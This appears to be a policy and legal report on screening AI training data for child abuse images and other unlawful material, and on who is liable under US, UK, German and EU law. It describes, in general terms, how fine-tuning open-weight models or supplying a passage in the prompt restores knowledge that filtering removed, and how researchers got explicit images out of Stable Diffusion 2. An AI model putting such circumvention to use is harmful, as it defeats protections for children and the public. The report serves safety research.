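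How much false flags matter depends on what the organisation does with them. If it deletes every flagged picture, losing 5,850 lawful ones from 5.85 billion makes no difference to a model trained on the rest. If someone checks each flag for ten seconds, the work takes about three working days with the tool in the example, but about eight years for one person with a tool whose false-positive rate is one in a thousand. If the organisation reports every flag to a hotline unchecked, the hotline's staff have to deal with the mistakes.

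### Amazon's million reports

In 2025 Amazon scanned public web data for known child sexual abuse images before training its models, and automatically reported matches to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC) without checking them. Public accounts of this were wrong twice before Amazon released proper figures.

In July 2025 *The New York Times* reported that NCMEC had received 485,000 AI-related reports in six months, 380,000 of them from Amazon. The headline was about AI-generated images flooding the internet, but Amazon was reporting old photographs that had turned up in training data. Riana Pfefferkorn, in *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics*, traces the confusion to NCMEC's reporting form, which had a single box marked "Generative AI". Companies ticked it for newly generated images, users' text requests and material found in training data.

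Bloomberg established in January 2026 that none of Amazon's reports concerned AI-generated material. The Star's *Amazon found 'high volume' of child sex abuse material*, which reprints the story, explains that Amazon had compared the files with a database of known images of real victims. An Amazon spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company used an "over-inclusive threshold", which produced "a high percentage of false positives", but did not give the percentage. The use of a database of known images encouraged a second mistake, that Amazon had found hundreds of thousands of known abuse images. Pfefferkorn's letter, written the same day, described all 380,000 reports as matches to known CSAM.

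Amazon (2026) disclosed the percentage on April 22, in its reply to a letter about the reports from Senator Charles Grassley, who chairs the Senate Judiciary Committee. The year's reports totaled 1,098,047 instances of possible CSAM. Amazon's staff had since reviewed them and confirmed 4,376. The company retracted the other 1,093,671, so 99.60% of the reports were false.

These figures supersede the January accounts, but older numbers are still in use. Kale and colleagues, for example, open their 2026 paper by citing more than 440,000 reports of "AI-generated material" in the first half of 2025, which are probably largely Amazon's mistaken matches.

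Amazon didn't disclose in its reply how many files it scanned, so nobody outside the company can work out the false-positive rate. If it scanned ten billion, the rate was about one in 9,000. Amazon could then truthfully have called its scanner more than 99.98% accurate on lawful files, even though nearly everything it reported would have been wrong.

Amazon's reports were of little use even when they were right, because they left out the web address where the image was found. Fallon McNulty, who runs NCMEC's tipline, told Bloomberg, "There's nothing then that can be done with those reports." Investigators learn nothing new about the picture from a match with a catalogued image, because they already have it and may have identified the child years ago. They need to know where this copy was, who posted it and whether it is still online. With an address, NCMEC can ask the website to take the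 picture down, and the police can ask who uploaded it.

According to NCMEC's reply to Pfefferkorn, Amazon sent neither the file nor its hash, so NCMEC could not check the matches itself. It learned about the false positives only in January 2026, around a week before it replied. By then, daily reports from Amazon's AI division had risen from 84 in 2024 to more than 2,000 in the first half of 2025. Pfefferkorn faults Amazon for the reports, and both organisations for letting the misunderstanding last so long. It is odd that they did not resolve it privately, since Amazon helps to fund NCMEC and has a seat on its board.

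In January, Amazon explained the missing addresses by saying "we don't have the data that comprises an actionable report". By April it had identified addresses, "where available", for the confirmed images and passed them on. Amazon doesn't say how many, but evidently it could have supplied some of them all along. Keeping the crawler's record of each file's address takes a few dozen bytes per file and would let a developer include the source in every report automatically.

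Amazon deserves credit for screening its data and, before training, removing everything it flagged. A loose threshold is sensible for deciding what to delete, but Amazon was wrong to use the same threshold for deciding what to report. It has since added filters that it says substantially reduce false positives, and it promises more detail in future reports where it has any.

### Illegal pictures from lawful ingredients

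Removing every abuse image from the training data may not stop a model from producing such images, because image generators combine things they have learned separately. Kale and colleagues demonstrated this with harmless features. They trained models on pictures of blonde people and pictures of people wearing glasses, with no picture that showed both. With enough examples of each, the models could generate blonde people in glasses. A model may likewise combine what it learned from ordinary photographs of children and lawful adult pornography.

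The nonprofits Thorn and All Tech Is Human recommend that developers remove pictures of children from any dataset that contains adult sexual content. *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation* (Creţu, Kireev and colleagues, 2025) tests how well this works.

Of more than 20 automatic methods for finding pictures of children, the best found 93.9% of those in a sample from the dataset CC3M, but wrongly flagged 35% of the pictures without children. It combined a model that examines both picture and caption with a list of 556 words associated with childhood. Some of the errors occurred because it also looked for those words inside longer ones, and a search for "brat" will match "celebration". If 7% of the pictures in a dataset of two billion show children, a method that misses 6% of the pictures of children will leave more than eight million of them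 in the dataset.

Next, the team trained image generators from scratch on filtered and unfiltered versions of two datasets. Generating CSAM is illegal even for research, so they used a child wearing glasses as a stand-in and asked people to judge whether the generated pictures showed a child wearing glasses. The team then calculated how many attempts it took to reach a 95% chance of at least one success. If a single attempt succeeds with probability r, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − r)ⁿ.

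With ordinary prompts, the filtered models needed 12 attempts on CC3M, which corresponds to a success rate of nearly a quarter, and 9 on LAION-Face, a larger dataset. Success was significantly rarer than with the unfiltered models, and the children looked about 15 years old on average instead of seven or eight. But Creţu and colleagues suggest that a developer might want an attacker to need about 20 years, and a computer with a suitable processor can make 12 pictures in minutes.

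The protection largely disappears if the developer releases an open-weight model, because anyone can download and alter it. After a little further training on 1,000 ordinary pictures of children, the CC3M model needed only one more attempt than the unfiltered version, and the LAION-Face model needed no extra attempts.

Creţu and colleagues also considered what would happen if filtering were perfect. Stable Diffusion 1.4 was trained before the Pokémon character Sprigatito existed, and no prompt they tried produced it. After they trained the model further on 200 pictures of Sprigatito, 87 of its next 100 pictures showed Sprigatito wearing glasses. They concluded that filtering gives limited protection to models that a company keeps on its own servers and none to open-weight models.

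Filtering also made the LAION-Face model worse at an ordinary task, drawing playgrounds, probably because most playground pictures with a face in them show children.

Glasses are an imperfect stand-in for nudity. The models had seen many adults in glasses, whereas a developer could try to remove both sexual material and children from the training data. Creţu and colleagues did not test that combination. Results from filtering out sexual material alone are discouraging, though. The developers of Stable Diffusion 2 left out the pictures that LAION had scored as most likely to be unsafe, but researchers later got sexually explicit images out of the models.

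### Removing knowledge from language models

Filtering has worked considerably better on text. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to keep a language model from learning biology that could help someone make a weapon. A program first searched the documents for terms on a technical vocabulary list. Documents with fewer than two such terms, over 90% of the total, were kept without further checks. In the two-stage version, a classifier then selected which of the remaining documents to remove. Filtering took less than 1% of the computation needed for training.

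O'Brien and colleagues chose to remove too much data rather than too little. Their strongest filter used no classifier and removed every document containing enough listed terms, which came to about 8% of the main training data. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) on filtered and unfiltered data.

When questions about the hazardous topics weren't multiple choice, the filtered models did no better than chance. They did as well as the unfiltered model on tests of general knowledge. They also resisted relearning the hazardous knowledge through 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens (words or parts of words) of the relevant science, more than ten times what the best methods applied after training could withstand.

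Filtering gave less protection when the prompt supplied the information. Given a passage containing the answer, the filtered models could use it nearly as well as unfiltered ones, so a model with a web search tool may regain much of the knowledge that filtering removed. Circuit breaking, a method applied after training to scramble the model's processing of the forbidden topic, helped. But no defence that O'Brien and colleagues tried withstood further training combined with a supplied passage.

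These results don't contradict those of Creţu and colleagues. The results probably differ because of how much an attacker has to put back. An image generator trained on pictures of millions of adults already has most of what it needs to draw a child, and pictures of children are also common. Advanced virology consists of thousands of facts, few of which follow from the others. Filtering seems most useful against specialised knowledge that appears in few documents, and least useful against a simple visual idea that the model can assemble from common ones. However, O'Brien and colleagues measured answers to exam questions rather than success in a laboratory, and much larger models may be better at working out what the filter removed.

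### What partial cleaning can guarantee

Partial cleaning cannot currently guarantee that a model will be unable to produce abuse images. Kale and colleagues list as an open problem whether removing, say, 99.9% of such images from the training data would be enough. Experiments with harmless features suggest that a model needs a minimum number of examples before it can combine two ideas. If so, cleaning would work once fewer examples than that remained. But nobody knows the number for a commercial model, and a fixed detection rate leaves more examples behind as datasets grow. The law against generating CSAM also prevents researchers from testing whether a cleaned model can produce it.

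A regulator could therefore sensibly require a developer to state which lists and classifiers it used, at what thresholds, and how many flags were correct, but not to prove that its cleaning had made the model safe. Amazon's reply to Senator Grassley gives the number of correct flags, which is more informative than an assurance that the company scans its data.

Possessing abuse images is illegal, and every further copy harms the person in it again, so there is reason to remove them from training data regardless of what the model can do afterwards. In a summary of their work, *Child Safety Necessitates New Approaches to AI Safety*, Kale, Portnoff and colleagues judge it prohibitively expensive to retrain a finished model from scratch when someone finds CSAM in its data. Cheaper methods of removing the images' influence from a model offer only a probability that they no longer affect its output.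 A developer that screens its data before training avoids having to choose between retraining and these methods for every image it catches.

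## Who is liable under existing law

If a curator publishes a link to an abuse image in a dataset, and a developer downloads the image and trains a model on it without either of them noticing, probably neither has committed an offence under American criminal law. If the image were a stock photograph, the photographer could sue both for copying it, whether or not they had noticed. If it showed an identifiable person, European data protection law could require each of them to have a legal ground for using it. Abuse images carry by far the heaviest penalties, but because those penalties depend on knowledge, the law requires less checking for abuse images than for stock photographs or pictures of identifiable people.

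### Knowing possession and the duty to report

US federal law prohibits knowingly possessing, receiving or distributing CSAM (Pfefferkorn, 2024, *Addressing Computer-Generated Child Sex Abuse Imagery*). A developer who unknowingly holds CSAM therefore commits no offence. Deliberate ignorance is a riskier defence, because American courts treat people as knowing a fact if they believed it highly probable and took deliberate steps to avoid confirming it.

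Anyone can estimate the probability that a set of training images includes abuse images. Thiel's audit of LAION-5B found about 0.55 suspected abuse images per million links. A developer who downloaded ten million images at random from a list with that rate should have expected five or six suspected abuse images, and had about a 0.4% chance of getting none. Since the audit, a developer who downloads a similar unscreened list can be almost certain of holding abuse images without knowing which files they are. It is unclear whether a court would consider that knowing possession. The prosecutor would also have to show that the developer deliberately avoided looking, which is difficult when federal law doesn't require anyone to look.

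Federal law requires online service providers to report apparent CSAM to NCMEC once they discover it on their services, but the statute, 18 U.S.C. 2258A, expressly does not require them to search for it. A provider is, roughly, a company that carries or stores other people's messages and files. A host such as Hugging Face probably qualifies, but crawlers that keep their own copies of public pages and volunteer groups that publish datasets probably don't, so they may have no duty to report even the CSAM they find.

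They may not keep abuse images either. Congress provided a defence for people who promptly destroy or report such images, but only if they had fewer than three. The defence could cover someone who comes across a picture while browsing, but it would not have helped a curator who had the thousand or so images that outside bodies confirmed in LAION-5B.

Providers that do look for CSAM also have an incentive to over-report. According to Pfefferkorn, a provider that fails to report real CSAM risks prosecution and large fines, but one that reports innocent material runs little or no legal risk. Amazon's million mistaken reports are what one would expect from this incentive.

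*UK leaves client-side scanning out of new child safety rules* (Martin, 2026) reports that the UK regulator Ofcom has finalised rules requiring large platforms to look for CSAM in whatever users share publicly, including images that nobody has catalogued. The rules will take effect in February 2027 if Parliament approves them. They might not help with link datasets, since a platform could scan every image on its own servers without opening the URLs listed in a dataset.

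### Whether publishing a link counts

A LAION engineer guessed in 2021 that distributing a link to an abuse image could be illegal. The law is still unclear. In *United States v. Navrestad* (2008), the highest US military court held that a soldier who sent someone a link to a folder of abuse images had not distributed them, but civilian courts do not have to follow that decision. Germany, where LAION is based, punishes both making such material accessible to the public and possessing it, and publishing a link fits the first offence better.

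In either country, the prosecution would also have to prove what the curator knew or intended. Before December 2023, LAION could say that it had run a filter and believed the list was largely clean. Someone who still distributes the old list has had three years of public warnings that it contains illegal links, and so is in a much weaker position than LAION was, despite having had no part in making the list.

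### German law on those who provide models

In *Criminal Liability of Generative Artificial Intelligence Providers* (2026), Mojica-Hanke, Goger and colleagues work out when German law would punish the people behind an image generator that someone uses to make CSAM. Two public prosecutors from Bavaria's cybercrime office and two legal scholars analysed hypothetical scenarios separately, then resolved their disagreements. Their conclusions don't bind any court, but the cybercrime office would presumably handle many real cases.

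German criminal law applies only to individuals, so the company's legal representative is at risk of liability, rather than the company or, usually, its engineers. The CSAM offences require intent, which includes consciously accepting a risk but not mere carelessness. The user who asks a model for CSAM is the main offender, and the person responsible for the model can be guilty of aiding the offence if they foresaw it and went ahead regardless.

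Prosecutors would look for signs of that acceptance in the provider's safeguards. Up-to-date measures against misuse make a conviction unlikely, while missing or outdated ones may suggest that the provider accepted the risk. The first measure Mojica-Hanke and colleagues list is ensuring that the training data contains no illegal content. A developer in Germany therefore has a reason to screen its data, even though the criminal code does not require it to.

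Terms of use that forbid making CSAM do not shield the provider from liability, and a prosecutor may use them as evidence that the provider foresaw the risk. By the same reasoning, a curator's statement that the filter may have missed some illegal images could count against the curator, though a serious attempt to remove those images ought to carry more weight than the statement.

Liability tends to shift towards the user. If a second company modifies a model, it takes on most of the liability, because the original developer is further from the offence. A dataset curator is further away still, and a crawler furthest, so neither is likely to be held liable for what a model later produces. However, a provider that sold its users' stored pictures, knowing that some were CSAM, could itself be charged as a distributor. The same would presumably apply to a curator who knowingly sold a dataset containing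 CSAM.

Under German and EU law, hosts are not liable for illegal material that users store with them until they actually know of it, and then they must act without delay.

### Whether the trained model is itself illegal

A developer who discovers abuse images in its training data can delete the files but still has a model trained on them. American law does not appear to make it a crime to possess or distribute such a model. Pfefferkorn describes this as a gap because the statute covers images, and a model is not an image file.

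The training data can nevertheless affect the legal status of a model's output. The US Supreme Court has held that the Constitution protects wholly virtual sexual images of children, unless they are obscene, because making them harms no real child. Pfefferkorn thinks courts would probably withhold that protection if the model was trained on photographs of real abuse. If so, two people could generate similar images of nonexistent children with different models, and only one might be breaking the law, because of photographs in a dataset neither had seen. Prosecutors would have to prove what was in that dataset, which is hard when the developer hasn't published it.

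Pfefferkorn suggests that Congress could prohibit trafficking in models trained on real abuse images. The United Kingdom instead chose a test based on the model's purpose. The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* creates an offence of making, possessing or supplying anything "made or adapted" for creating abuse images, punishable by up to five years in prison. Suppliers have a defence if they neither knew nor had reason to suspect what it was, and hosts are exempt if they remove it promptly once they know. The government had not brought the offence into force by August 2026.

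The choice of test matters for models like Stable Diffusion 1.5. Its developers made it for general use but trained it on data that included links to abuse images. A law based on training data could cover it, but the British offence would not. The Home Office says in its factsheet on the Act that the offence "will not criminalise AI developers" and will target offenders who optimise models for abuse. That is fair to developers who were merely careless, but it means they face no consequences under this law for their carelessness.

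### How possession law hampers auditing and testing

The ban on possessing abuse images also applies to people trying to get rid of them. It obstructs both auditing datasets, which involves finding existing illegal images, and testing models, which involves trying to generate new ones. Thiel audited LAION-5B without breaking the ban by leaving a matching service and a Canadian charity to examine the pictures.

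There is no such workaround for testing a model. IWF (2025) pointed out that testers could commit an offence by inadvertently creating criminal imagery. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) explains in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* that most companies have therefore relied on "indirect and imperfect methods". The experiments by Creţu and colleagues with pictures of children in glasses, for example, were both indirect and imperfect.

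On November 12, 2025, the British government proposed a remedy in the form of a legal defence for authorised testers. Hanson (2025), a Home Office minister, wrote in a letter about the *Crime and Policing Bill* that the defence would cover extreme pornography and intimate images made without consent as well as CSAM. An earlier version of the bill had dealt only with image generators built for abuse. The IWF expected the authorised testers to include itself, AI developers and other child protection bodies. AISI spoke of "a small number of organisations" working under strict conditions.

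Sections 111 and 112 of the Act, in force since June 29, 2026, allow the Home Secretary to make regulations that protect authorised testers from prosecution for a long list of offences, including possession of indecent photographs of children. The regulations can set conditions, fees and fines for breaches. As of early December 2026, the government appears not to have made any, so a British company that tests its model directly still has no defence to rely on.

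The defence may not help dataset auditors even then. The Act defines testing as finding out whether technology was made for creating prohibited material, or whether someone could use it that way. A person who searches a dataset to delete illegal pictures is instead finding out what the data contains. An auditor might argue that inspecting the training data is an activity "in connection with" testing a model, which the Act also covers, but a volunteer would be unwise to risk prison on that argument. Ministers can add offences to the list by regulation, but the Act gives them no similar power to widen the definition of testing.

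OpenAI's *Protecting Children in the Age of Generative AI* (2026) proposes that US states create a safe harbour for good-faith efforts to detect and report child exploitation, preserve evidence and conduct safety research. The safe harbour would cover red-teaming, which means deliberately trying to make a model misbehave. OpenAI also wants federal protection for red-teaming with images, worked out with the Department of Justice. A state safe harbour alone would be of limited use, because federal prosecutors could still bring charges.

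The proposal does not mention training data, although "detect child exploitation" could cover screening it. OpenAI adds that the safe harbour should not protect "negligent, reckless, or unlawful conduct". Excluding unlawful conduct is circular, because testers need a safe harbour when their work would otherwise be unlawful. A legislature would therefore have to specify which acts it permits.

Britain's system of named testers seems safer than a general good-faith defence, which offenders would certainly try to use. But it favours established organisations, whereas the person who audited LAION-5B was a researcher following up a tip. A licence that expressly covered datasets and that universities could get quickly would do more for training data than either scheme does now.

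### Personal data that someone collected unlawfully

Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), every organisation that decides why and how to use personal data is a "controller" and needs its own legal ground, such as the person's consent or a legitimate interest that outweighs theirs. Crawlers, curators and developers all make such decisions, so each is responsible for its own use if the GDPR applies to it, which is less certain for an American nonprofit than for a German one.

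A curator of links cannot simply refer people to the website. In *Google Spain* (2014), the EU's Court of Justice held that a search engine is responsible for the links it shows in a search for someone's name, separately from the site that published the page. If the dataset entry identified the patient, a European authority would therefore be unlikely to accept a LAION author's answer that the website was responsible for the leaked medical records.

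Developers also need to know whether a curator's breach makes everything built on the data unlawful. MediaLaws' *Tainted Training Data and AI* compares two answers from an Austrian case. AZ Direct, an address publisher, was allowed to share people's details only for advertising, but it passed them to CRIF, a credit agency, which used them to calculate and sell credit scores. The Austrian data protection authority gave one answer in March 2023, when it ruled that the unlawful transfer made all later use of the data unlawful, whatever legal ground CRIF had.

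On appeal, the Federal Administrative Court also found against both companies, but for separate reasons. AZ Direct had shared the data beyond its permitted purpose, and CRIF had no legal ground of its own to use it. The court did not need to derive CRIF's breach from AZ Direct's, which leaves room for a later user with a good legal ground to use data that someone else collected improperly.

The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national authorities, took a similar approach to AI in its Opinion 28/2024, adopted in December 2024. It considers a developer that processed personal data unlawfully to build a model, and distinguishes three scenarios:

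1. The model still contains personal data, and the same company goes on to use it. Authorities decide case by case how far the original breach makes the later use unlawful.
2. The model still contains personal data, and a different company uses it. That company must carry out an "appropriate assessment" of whether the developer built the model unlawfully.
3. The developer makes the model anonymous before anyone uses it. If the model really involves no personal data any longer, the original breach does not affect its later operation.

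The assessment in the second scenario is the closest thing to due diligence in any of these bodies of law. According to MediaLaws, the company should consider where the data came from and whether an authority or court has found a breach, and it must check riskier models more thoroughly. A developer's own declaration that it complies with the EU AI Act is not conclusive.

The Board is right to reject the idea that unlawful training automatically makes later use of a model unlawful, since almost every large model has probably learned from some personal data that someone should not have collected. But a company using the model can only assess what the developer tells it, which may be very little. The Board doesn't say what follows when a careful company asks and gets no useful answer. If authorities accept the attempt as sufficient, developers will have a good reason to keep withholding information.

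The original developer remains liable in all three scenarios. Authorities can fine it and order it to delete the unlawful data. If that isn't enough, they can order it to delete the whole dataset or the model, provided the measure is proportionate. The third scenario is rather generous, because a developer can collect data unlawfully and still benefit from it if it can show that no personal data remains in the model.

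France's data protection authority, CNIL, gave more practical guidance on scraping in June 2025. It accepts that a developer may rely on legitimate interests if it decides in advance what to collect, filters out data it does not need and avoids sites whose operators object to scraping through robots.txt or similar means. A developer using an old crawl cannot do most of this afterwards, so it has to rely on the crawler having done it.

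Dataset hosts may face greater liability after *Russmedia*, which the Court of Justice decided in December 2025. The Romanian case concerned a false online advertisement that presented a woman as selling sex and showed her pictures and telephone number. The court held that the marketplace was jointly responsible with the advertiser for the personal data, had to check for sensitive data before publication and could not rely on the ordinary liability exemption for hosts. A library of datasets differs from a marketplace, and it is unclear whether the ruling covers one. If it does, a host would have to check a dataset for sensitive data, such as medical records, before publishing it rather than wait for a complaint.

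### Copyright and the separate act of copying

Copyright has produced the most litigation over training data and the clearest division of responsibility among the organisations involved. Each organisation is liable for the copies it makes unless an exception covers them. It is liable even if it did not know the copying was infringing, although knowledge can increase the damages.

Robert Kneschke, a German photographer, sued LAION for downloading one of his pictures from a stock agency's website. LAION had made the copy only to compare the picture with its description. In September 2024 the Hamburg Regional Court held that the download counted as copying under copyright law, but that German law's exception for scientific research permitted it. The exception applied even though companies could also use the dataset, because LAION had released it free of charge for research.

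The Hamburg Higher Regional Court dismissed Kneschke's appeal in December 2025. It found that LAION could also rely on the broader exception for text and data mining, which is open to anyone, including businesses, unless the owner has objected in machine-readable form. The agency's terms of use forbade automated downloading, but they were written in ordinary prose, and the court was not satisfied that software in 2021 could have read this as an objection. It allowed a further appeal to Germany's Federal Court of Justice.

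Both courts dealt only with LAION's own download. A developer that later uses LAION's list makes its own copy from the original website, usually for profit, and so cannot rely on the research exception that covered LAION's copy. It must check for objections itself, and software is now very good at reading objections written in prose.

In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, a federal judge in California similarly assessed a single developer's acts separately. In June 2025 the judge, William Alsup, ruled that training language models on books was fair use, the American exception for certain unlicensed copying. He also ruled that Anthropic had been entitled to buy printed books and scan them. But he refused to excuse the company for downloading more than seven million books from pirate sources to build a permanent library. Anthropic settled the claims over pirated books for $1.5 billion, according to *Where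 US Courts Stand on AI Training*, an article in The Rio Times (2026).

Anthropic's pirated books included Books3, a collection that someone else had compiled for training. That was no defence, since Anthropic had made its own copy. The ruling also gives developers a reason to keep records of provenance.

*No Retroactive Cure for Infringement during Training* (Utsunomiya, Isonuma et al., 2026) argues that infringement by unlawful copying is complete once the developer saves the file, so later filtering the model's output or making the model "unlearn" a book can reduce the damages but cannot erase the liability. This seems right, and Judge Alsup reasoned similarly that buying a book after pirating it did not undo the piracy.

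The rest of their case is weaker. They start from the premise that training on copyrighted work without permission is itself an infringement, and they cite *Bartz* for its treatment of pirated libraries, although that ruling held that the training was lawful. They also argue that a model's weights, the numbers it has learned, can count as a copy of the works. Courts disagreed about this in November 2025. The High Court in London held that Stable Diffusion was not an infringing copy because it did not store the pictures it was trained on, while a Munich court found that OpenAI's models did contain copies of song lyrics they had memorised. If the Munich view prevails, anyone who hosts or passes on such a model is passing on copies.

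Hosts are the least exposed to copyright liability. Both American and EU law generally protect them from damages for what users upload if they remove it promptly after a proper complaint. Crawlers have no equivalent protection for pages they chose to copy, so Common Crawl would have to rely on fair use or another exception.

### Whether a dataset can be a defective component

The EU's new Product Liability Directive applies to products that reach the market after December 9, 2026. It treats software, including AI systems, as a product, so people can claim compensation from the developer of a defective model without proving that the developer was careless. The defect must have caused death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, property damage or the loss of private data, and distress alone does not qualify.

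Injured people can also sue the maker of a defective component, which the directive defines as any tangible or intangible item, raw material or related service that is part of a product or connected to it. A training dataset could well meet this definition, since it fits the term "raw material".

Under the directive's recitals, however, information is not a product, and the rules do not cover the content of digital files such as e-books. A developer also ships the model without the dataset, so it is debatable whether the dataset is part of the product. The recitals do allow that a continuous supply of traffic data can be a related service in a navigation system. A training dataset falls somewhere between an e-book and traffic data, and no court has yet had to decide which it resembles more.

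The answer may not matter for most published datasets, because the directive covers only products supplied in the course of a commercial activity. A volunteer group that gives its dataset away would probably not be liable, but a company that sells datasets is at greater risk. Under the recitals, a company that builds open-source software into a commercial product is liable for defects in that software, and the volunteers who wrote it are not. Applied to data, this would make the developer liable for the curator's mistakes, which is sensible if only the developer can pay.

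Claimants would still have to show that a particular fault in the data caused their harm. The directive makes this easier by letting courts order disclosure of evidence and, in technically difficult cases, presume that the product was defective or caused the harm.

### Where nobody is answerable

The largest gap concerns abuse images that nobody has noticed. Each organisation can truthfully say it did not know about them, and American law does not require any of them to look. The first to look takes on a legal problem that the others have avoided. A second gap concerns lawful but harmful material, such as racist abuse or bad medical advice. None of these laws applies to it as data unless it is also somebody's copyrighted work or personal information. Otherwise, a claim arises only if a model trained on it later injures someone.

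The table shows who is liable for items that no one has yet identified as problems, which make up nearly all of a dataset of billions.

| | Abuse image (US criminal law) | Personal data (EU) | Copyrighted work (US and EU) | Injury caused by the model (EU) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crawler | Nobody, without knowledge | Crawler, if the GDPR applies to it | Crawler, unless an exception covers the copy | Probably not the crawler |
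| Dataset curator | Nobody, without knowledge; unclear for links even with it | Curator, probably including for links and captions | Curator, even for a brief copy, unless an exception covers it | Doubtful, and probably not if the dataset is non-commercial |
| Host | Nobody, until the host discovers it and must report it | Unclear since *Russmedia* | Usually nobody, until someone complains | Probably not the host |
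| Model developer | Nobody, without knowledge | Developer, for its own use | Developer, unless an exception covers the copy | Developer, if the model is defective |

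## Rules and promises to screen or disclose training data

The laws on possession, copyright and injury mostly apply after something has gone wrong, but some newer rules and promises cover what companies do beforehand. The EU and California require developers to publicly describe their training data, and a Chinese standard limits how much of it may be illegal or harmful. A bill in the US Senate, the PROACTIV AI Data Act, would encourage developers and some dataset curators to screen for CSAM. Eleven companies have also made child-safety promises to the nonprofit Thorn, including a promise to screen any data they train on.

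| | Who has the duty | What they must do | Who checks | If they fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Developers of general-purpose models | Publish a summary of training content | The EU's AI Office | Fine of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Chinese standard | Companies offering generative AI to the public in China | Test each source, and samples of all the data | The company or an assessor it hires | No penalty in the standard, but the company may struggle to register its service |
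| California's AB 2013 | Developers of generative AI offered to Californians | Publish documentation on 12 topics | The state, if it chooses to | Probably a lawsuit under the state's unfair competition law |
| PROACTIV bill | Nobody; developers and "data collectors" may volunteer | Follow a federal framework for finding, removing and reporting CSAM | Nobody in particular | Loss of protection from some lawsuits |
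| Thorn commitments | The companies that signed | Avoid, detect, remove and report CSAM in training data | Nobody | Nothing |

Apart from the Senate bill, these rules and promises all apply to the company that builds or offers the model. They don't require a crawler, curator or host to check training data unless it also builds or offers a model.

### The EU's public summary

Article 53(1)(d) of the AI Act applies to anyone who puts a general-purpose AI model (one that can do many kinds of task) on the European market, even if they give it away. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) prescribes the form of the summary. How much a developer must disclose depends on how it got the data:

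- For public datasets that others compiled, it names and links to each "large" one. A dataset is large if it makes up more than 3% of the public data of its type, such as text or images, that the developer used. A general description is enough for the rest.
- For pages it crawled itself, it names its crawlers, describes how they behave and lists the top 10% of domains by amount of content. Small companies list the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer.
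- For data it licensed from rights holders, it need only state that it has some and of what type.
- For other private datasets, it names the main ones if the public already knows of them, and otherwise describes them in general terms.

It must also disclose whether it trained on its users' data or on the output of other AI models.

A small dataset can do harm without reaching the 3% threshold. NudeNet, which contained nearly 680 harmful images of minors, has a little over 700,000 images. A developer that used more than about 25 million images from public datasets could include NudeNet without naming it. The list of domains would show that a developer had crawled a pirate library heavily. It would be much less informative about abuse images, because Thiel found some of them on Reddit and WordPress, which would appear on almost any developer's list.

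The domain list covers only pages that a developer crawls itself. A developer that takes the same pages from Common Crawl, which the Commission gives as an example of a public dataset, can instead name the archive and describe broadly how it chose the parts it used. Outsiders can search Common Crawl to see which pages were available to the developer, but they can't tell which ones it kept after filtering.

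The template deals with illegal content in a short final section, where the developer must describe in general terms its measures for avoiding or removing such content, such as blacklists, keywords or classifiers. The template does not oblige the developer to take any such measures, though the Commission calls them "advisable" where the data is likely to include illegal material, particularly CSAM and terrorist content. The developer also need not give details of its internal practices, so it can leave out its screening thresholds and how many of its flags were correct. The latter figure showed that almost all of Amazon's reports were false positives.

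A separate code of practice, which developers may choose to sign, goes somewhat further. According to Thorn's *Safety by Design* (2025), the organisation's lobbying got the code to require companies to document how they remove CSAM from training data. Developers who sign the copyright chapter also promise to copy only works they can lawfully access when they crawl, and to obey robots.txt. But Kyrychenko, Mudryi and Chaklosh (2026), in *Copyright in AI Pre-Training Data Filtering*, object that the authorities have to trust a developer's account of its filtering, and verify it only after someone reports or detects an infringement.

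The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, has been able to enforce the duty to publish a summary since August 2, 2026. It may check whether a developer filled in the template correctly and demand corrections, but it will not check whether particular works were in the data. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, developers have until August 2, 2027 to publish summaries for models on the market before August 2025. These summaries may have gaps if developers explain why the information is missing or too burdensome to recover.

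The largest developers were slow to comply. In *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) found no summaries from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral or xAI in January 2026, five months after the duty began to apply to new models. Google and OpenAI had told the news site Euractiv that they were working to understand the requirements. The researchers did find four summaries from smaller organisations and a similar document for Microsoft's Phi-4, and graded all five on up to 242 points.

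Apertus, a family of models from the Swiss AI Initiative, did best, with an A for transparency and an A+ for usefulness. Microsoft's Phi-4 got a D and an F. Microsoft had answered a question about whether it trained on public data by saying that it "follows all relevant laws and regulations pertaining to personal information". However, Microsoft released Phi-4 in December 2024, so its summary isn't due until August 2027, and the company never labelled the document as a summary.

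The grades reflect how clearly and fully the developers filled in the template, since Blankvoort and colleagues could not compare the answers with the data. Bria AI got a B+ and an A for a summary stating that it trains only on licensed data, and the template requires very little information about such data. Apertus and Hugging Face's SmolLM3 scored 100% for transparency on scraped data, apparently because they had done no crawling themselves and most of the questions didn't apply. Still, these small organisations produced decent summaries, which makes it harder for Google or OpenAI to argue that the task is too difficult.

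### California's AB 2013 and xAI's lawsuit

California gave developers until January 1, 2026 to document generative AI systems released since January 2022, whereas the EU allows until August 2027 for models that were on the market before August 2025. California's law also applies to anyone who substantially modifies a system, for example by retraining it. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) lists the 12 topics that the documentation must cover, including the sources or owners of the datasets, when the developer collected the data, and whether it contains personal information or copyrighted works. The removal of illegal content is not one of the topics, although developers must explain whether and why they cleaned the data.

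The documents published so far give little detail. OpenAI groups the data for all its systems by broad source, such as public material, partnerships, users and synthetic data, and gives a start date of around 2018. An illustrator could learn from this that OpenAI uses public material, but not whether that includes the illustrator's website.

Elon Musk's xAI sued to block the law in December 2025, calling it a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime", according to Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). xAI argues that the law forces it to speak, in breach of the First Amendment, and that even a partial account of its sources could show rivals what to collect. California replies that the summaries are factual statements about a product, which states have more freedom to require, and that xAI has not identified a specific secret it would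 have to publish. The Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026), a brief from a free-speech organisation at Columbia University, supports the state.

A federal judge refused in March 2026 to suspend the law while the case continues. The Ninth Circuit appeals court heard xAI's appeal of that refusal on November 18 and had not published a decision by November 28, so the law remains in force.

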